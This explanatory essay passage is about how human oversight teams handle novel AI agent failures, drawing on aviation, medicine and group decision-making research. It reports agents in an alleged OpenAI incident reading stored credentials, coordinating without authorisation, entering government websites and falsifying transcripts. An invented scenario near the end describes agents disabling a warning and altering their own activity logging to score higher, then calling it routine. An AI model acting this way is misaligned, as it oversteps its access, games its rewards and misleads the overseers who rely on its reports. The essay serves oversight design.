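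These are mostly one side's claims, and no court had ruled when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared. According to the article, the 80 cases were reported by OpenAI and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If employees did stay silent out of fear, that would be evidence of a steep authority gradient, but establishing that they did would require their testimony.

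California also disputes how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day. The accounts conflict less if OpenAI's alert revealed trouble inside its network and Hugging Face's evidence then revealed how far it had spread. A court might still have to decide who noticed first.

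Others who needed the information waited longer for it. In June, OpenAI's models had also entered Australian government websites without permission. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and accepted that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner.

### New rules, and what outsiders may publish

The plan for future incidents in OpenAI's report resembles consultative command. Responding to strange behaviour by agents may require specialists in security, safety and training, so the plan will specify which teams must take part. It will also "clarify decision rights", meaning it will settle who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or allow work to resume. This suggests that these rights were unclear in July, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

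The plan also relies on a list of behaviours, graded by severity, that staff must report upwards. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff should report a repeat of what the responders saw on 27 June. The list may help less with the next novel failure, which could begin with behaviour that looks harmless and that nobody has thought to include. OpenAI would also need a rule that staff report signs they can't explain, however mild they seem.

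Outsiders may soon see more of how OpenAI works. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November, the day of the lawsuit. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Employees' recollections are probably the best remaining evidence of who argued for what before the GPT-4o release and on 27 June.

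## Do the findings apply to teams overseeing AI systems?

OpenAI's responders in July 2026 were an *AI oversight team*, a group of people who monitor, test, approve, restrict or stop an AI system. Researchers have hardly studied how such teams make decisions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks. There appears to be no published experiment in which a group of people in charge of AI agents faced a novel failure.

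Advice for these teams therefore has to come mostly from other settings, and its usefulness depends on how closely those settings resemble AI oversight. The table compares the settings on six conditions that mattered in the earlier cases. Its entries are rough because AI oversight ranges from one engineer watching a coding agent to a whole company deciding on a release.

| Condition | Cockpit | Reactor control room | Trauma team | AI oversight team |
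|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds to about 45 minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds to an hour | Seconds to months |
| Practised procedures | Many | Many, very detailed | Routines in daily use | Few, often new |
| Spread of knowledge | Pilots know much the same things | Operators know much the same things | Specialists differ, and seniors usually know most | Specialists differ, and rank is a poor guide |
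| Likely source of shared mistakes | Instruments and training | Instruments and training | The first diagnosis | Dashboards, tests and AI summaries |
| Who decides | The captain | A supervisor | Usually the attending surgeon | Varies, and may be unclear |
| Feedback on past judgements | Frequent, in simulators | Frequent, in simulators | Frequent, from patients | Slow or missing |

### Speed, and the option to pause

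AI agents can do a lot of harm while people confer. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read an average of about three stored passwords and keys a minute, so a ten-minute discussion would have exposed roughly thirty more. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people will struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person supervising an agent has no real control if they step in after the change that matters.

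But a team can often pause its AI agents, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft. Once the agents have stopped, the team may have days to discuss even a baffling failure. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let one person stop the system without asking anyone, but not to let that person diagnose the problem alone.

Pausing an AI system isn't always safe. If the system is balancing a power network, a sudden stop could do more harm than the fault. The team would need a fallback it had already tested, such as an older program that could take over. Without one, the team would have to work out what was wrong while the system kept running, as the crew of United 232 had to do while flying the plane.

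### Few procedures and little feedback

An oversight team can practise steps such as cutting off an agent's access or handing over command, because they don't depend on what caused the failure. A leader can direct these steps as a surgeon directs a familiar resuscitation. But companies replace their AI models every few months, and a procedure written for one model may not suit the next. New kinds of failure will probably make up more of an oversight team's work than of a trauma team's, and that favours pooling judgement.

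Teams also get poor feedback. They never find out what a blocked release would have done, and they may not discover a hidden fault in an approved one for months. As a result, few people have a record of good judgements about new kinds of AI failure. A manager with 20 years in software may have no more experience of agents that coordinate with one another than someone who joined last year, although the manager probably knows better which systems share a network.

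The team therefore has little basis for giving anyone's opinion extra weight, but it also can't tell whether its members are accurate enough for a majority vote to help.

A team's confidence is a poor substitute for a record of what it checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They missed hidden defects when they ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. A team of five who all ran the same tests might have been just as satisfied with their work.

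### Specialists and clear roles

The best argument for pooling judgement is that no one specialist understands the whole system. A security engineer may notice strange network traffic, the engineer who trained the agents may know what behaviour the training rewarded, and a third person may know that some of the agents' tasks are impossible. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which one person monitors an AI system's technical performance while doctors check its individual outputs. The doctors might see a run of odd diagnoses without knowing that the software had just changed.

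Knowledge divided like this can easily produce a hidden profile. A meeting alone may not solve it, because specialists may not realise which of their facts matter to the others. Sometimes one person knows nearly everything relevant, such as the engineer who changed a setting an hour before the failure, and then the team should defer to her.

*Secure human oversight of AI* also lists clear roles among the conditions that affect oversight. Specialists from several departments may have no common superior below the chief executive, so command could be less clear than in a cockpit. A company can fix this by naming the decision-maker in advance, which is easier than fixing poor feedback.

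### The same screen, and a system that can mislead

Overseers often rely on the same dashboard, tests or AI-written summary. If the summary leaves out an important event, everyone who reads it can make the same error, and adding readers helps little.

AI assistance doesn't always make people's errors more alike, though. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer with or without help from an AI. Without it, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%, though votes would have reached 75.6% if errors had been independent. People who had the AI's help during the task were more accurate, and their remaining errors were more varied, so they gained more from voting. Perhaps the AI corrected mistakes that many of them shared. In a novel failure, an AI could just as easily lead many people to make the same new mistake.

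An AI system may also produce misleading evidence because that evidence satisfies its supervisors, which has no real match in aircraft. The iced speed sensors on Air France 447 gave false readings, but not because those readings would satisfy the pilots. An AI agent may write the record of its own work, and its training may have rewarded it for passing checks. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some of their transcripts. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that an AI's deceptive or overly accommodating behaviour can give its human colleagues false confidence.

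Asking the agent to explain a misleading record may add nothing, because the explanation comes from the same source as the record. The team needs what *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls "an independent basis for judgment", such as network records on a machine the agents can't change. One person reading those records could help the team more than ten people reading the agents' summary.

### Groups that take an AI's advice

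The closest experiments study how people decide whether to accept an AI's advice, which is an easier job than supervising agents. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. Participants read short profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used.

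Everyone first practised on some profiles and learned the right answers, then judged six more. Individuals decided alone, while groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in reliance were statistically significant. Groups did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on only 57% of the profiles, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

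If these rates of reliance stayed the same, groups would be right more often than individuals whenever the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would be right in 72% of cases and individuals in 61%. If the AI was right only 30% of the time, as might happen in a novel failure, groups would be right in 45% of cases and individuals in 52%.

People may become more sceptical of an AI when a case is unusual. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people predicting reoffending were less likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions when the cases differed from its training data. We can't tell from that study whether groups would react the same way.

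Groups may have relied on the AI more partly because some used it as a tiebreaker. In the chat records, one member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The rule that everyone had to agree probably encouraged this. A named decision-maker could have settled the disagreement without the AI, though she might have followed it anyway.

The experiment also gave pooling little chance to help. Every group member saw the same profile, so nobody had information the others lacked, and the participants were online workers instead of specialists. The comparison wasn't perfectly random either, because 22 of the 93 individuals were meant to be in groups but couldn't find partners.

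Another way to use colleagues, close to consultative command, is to let one person decide when to ask for help. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2023) found that people who could choose when to get a colleague's opinion sometimes relied less on wrong AI advice, without rejecting more good advice. It may also matter whether a group deliberates before or after seeing the AI's advice, and Natali (2026) compares the two.

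### Can another AI supply the doubts?

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 120 groups made the same kind of prediction about defendants. A language model argued against the majority's view in some groups, and against the advice of the AI predicting reoffending in others. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

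Only the version of the devil's advocate that challenged the AI's advice throughout the discussion reliably improved accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate, and the evidence for it was thin (p = 0.047). If none of the four versions worked and the four comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about one time in six. No version reliably stopped groups from following the AI when it was wrong.

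The researchers also introduced a form of novelty by training the advising AI without any Black defendants who had few earlier offences. In the experiment, the AI was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The devil's advocate improved accuracy mainly on the familiar cases, so it helped less with the unfamiliar ones, where a team facing a novel failure would most need it. Members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest, so a company that asked its staff whether the method worked might abandon it for the wrong reason.

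An AI may be more useful for drawing out facts. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile about candidates for a job. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without being told which candidate was best. With this help, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

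Some of this improvement may have come from greater agreement rather than better information. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. When the model addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model. When it wrote to each member privately, they revealed 1.9, which wasn't reliably more than 1.7. Yet these groups were just as accurate as those the model addressed as a whole.

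AI help doesn't always make groups agree more, either. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies, with 879 participants in total, in which groups of three divided money between charities. The AI did not significantly increase consensus, and it measurably steered the groups' decisions, but participants still preferred to have it. The task had no right answer, so this doesn't contradict the hiring result. Still, a team that enjoys an AI's help shouldn't assume that it is making better decisions.

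An AI that voices dissent may also help junior members. One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated when an AI also disagreed with the majority, though the effect on decisions was subtle. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that lets a dissenting member send an objection privately to an AI, which raises it in the group without naming them. This could reduce the authority gradient, but it would also hide how the person knows. A report that someone tested a sensor that morning, for example, is much less persuasive if the team doesn't know who tested it.

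### Combining answers without a discussion

The best evidence for pooling human and AI judgements comes from a study of doctors who never spoke to each other. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had given for 2,133 written medical cases. They put the same cases to five language models and combined the answers with a formula. The formula gave more points to diagnoses ranked higher on a list and weighted each model's answers by its accuracy on other cases.

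Combining doctors with models worked better than using doctors or models alone. Four of the five models beat the average doctor, but adding a single doctor improved every model's results. When a model missed the right diagnosis completely, an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

This worked because doctors and models made different mistakes. The models agreed with one another more than with the doctors, especially when they were wrong. An oversight team that checks one AI's summary with another AI may therefore get a less independent opinion than it thinks. A person who has read the original records would probably be a better check.

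Zöller and colleagues caution that editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out very difficult or rare ones. All the diagnoses were already known to medicine, so none of the cases was a novel failure. The models date from around 2024, and stronger ones may leave doctors less to add. The formula also needed earlier cases to set the weight given to each source, and an oversight team has few such cases.

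Other ways of combining people and AI often do worse. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People who see an AI's answer first may no longer judge independently, which helped in the medical study. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore argues for combining separate judgements from people and AI instead of giving people the AI's advice.

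### What organisations do now

Companies that run large online services often appoint an *incident commander* when something fails. They adapted the role from a system that Californian fire services developed in the 1970s. In Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), the commander keeps track of the whole incident and assigns the work, while only the operations team changes the system. A commander who hands over the role must wait until the next person clearly accepts it, a step that was missing on Air France 447.

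The incident commander needn't be the most senior person or the best at diagnosis. The guide from PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting on-call staff, gives the commander authority over everyone on the call, whatever their usual rank. This is consultative command that doesn't depend on rank, and it suits a novel failure well. But companies adopted it from practical experience, and its popularity doesn't prove that it produces better decisions than the alternatives.

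The European Union's AI Act requires two people to agree in one narrow situation. Article 14(5) covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed it to 2 December 2027.

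Much of the rule's benefit depends on the word "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 4% of them, but if the errors correlate at 0.5, both confirm 12%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph could easily make correlated errors. The rule also gives each checker a veto, so it prevents more wrong actions than a majority vote would, but it also blocks more correct ones. It covers a routine check and is little help to a team that doesn't know what has gone wrong.

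AI companies' safety frameworks usually separate the people who advise from those who decide. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, after seeking comments from inside and outside the company.

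These arrangements also resemble consultative command, but they were mainly for planned decisions about new models. An on-call engineer who finds something strange at 2 a.m. needs to know what she may do before an advisory group can meet.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company uses AI agents to maintain its software overnight. The on-call engineer, who joined three months ago, notices that the agents have changed the settings of the program that records their actions. Every test passes, and the agents describe the change as routine maintenance in their summary. The company has no procedure for such a change, and nobody there has seen one before.

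She stops the agents at once, without asking permission. She cuts their network access and cancels their passwords, but keeps their files for others to examine. If an unnecessary stop costs $5,000 in delayed work, and leaving the agents running during a serious problem would cost $200,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 2.5%. The company should want her to stop the agents every time, even if nine in ten such alarms prove harmless.

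The incident commander then asks four people to spend 15 minutes writing separate diagnoses. Each gives the most likely cause, any facts the others may not have, and what else they would expect to find if that cause were correct. They don't read the agents' summary or one another's answers until they have finished.

The security engineer suspects an intruder because she found a log-in from an unfamiliar address. The engineer who trained the agents writes that, since last week, the agents have scored higher for nights without warnings. The operator of the recording program knows that a nearly full disk triggered a warning every night until yesterday. A colleague from another department has no theory but checked the disk and found it still nearly full.

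The last three answers suggest that the agents switched off the warning instead of clearing the disk. To test this, the commander has someone run a copy of the agents on an isolated computer with a nearly full disk. The copy switches off the warning too. If the copy had behaved well, that would have been weaker evidence, because agents may act differently in a test.

The company has named the head of operations in advance to decide when to restart. She asks the four how likely a restart is to be safe. Three say 90%, but the security engineer says 50%, because nobody has explained the log-in. The average is 80%, and a vote would probably favour restarting. But the head of operations waits, because the security engineer has a specific reason for her doubt and waiting would do little harm. By 09:30 they have traced the log-in to a new backup server. The head of operations then restarts the agents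 with the old scoring and without permission to change the recording program, and anyone on call may still stop them.

The steps differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | Main support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on call may stop the agents | Pilots who controlled the aircraft before conferring, and the arithmetic of costs | Analogy |
| People write separate diagnoses and list their own facts | Hidden-profile experiments, and the medical study by Zöller and colleagues | Experiments and data from other tasks |
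| They read the agents' summary last | Groups followed wrong AI advice more often than individuals did | Indirect experimental evidence |
| The team tests its explanation | Reactor crews in simulated leaks | Analogy |
| One named person decides on the restart | Air accidents, and the incident commander's role | Analogy |

Letting one person decide on the restart is the most debatable step. The air accidents suggest that a team needs to know who decides, but a company could meet that need just as well by naming two people who must both agree. Requiring agreement would make a dangerous restart less likely, though it would also increase the chance of a needless delay. This arrangement would suit agents that can do serious damage, provided the two people don't rely on the same summary.
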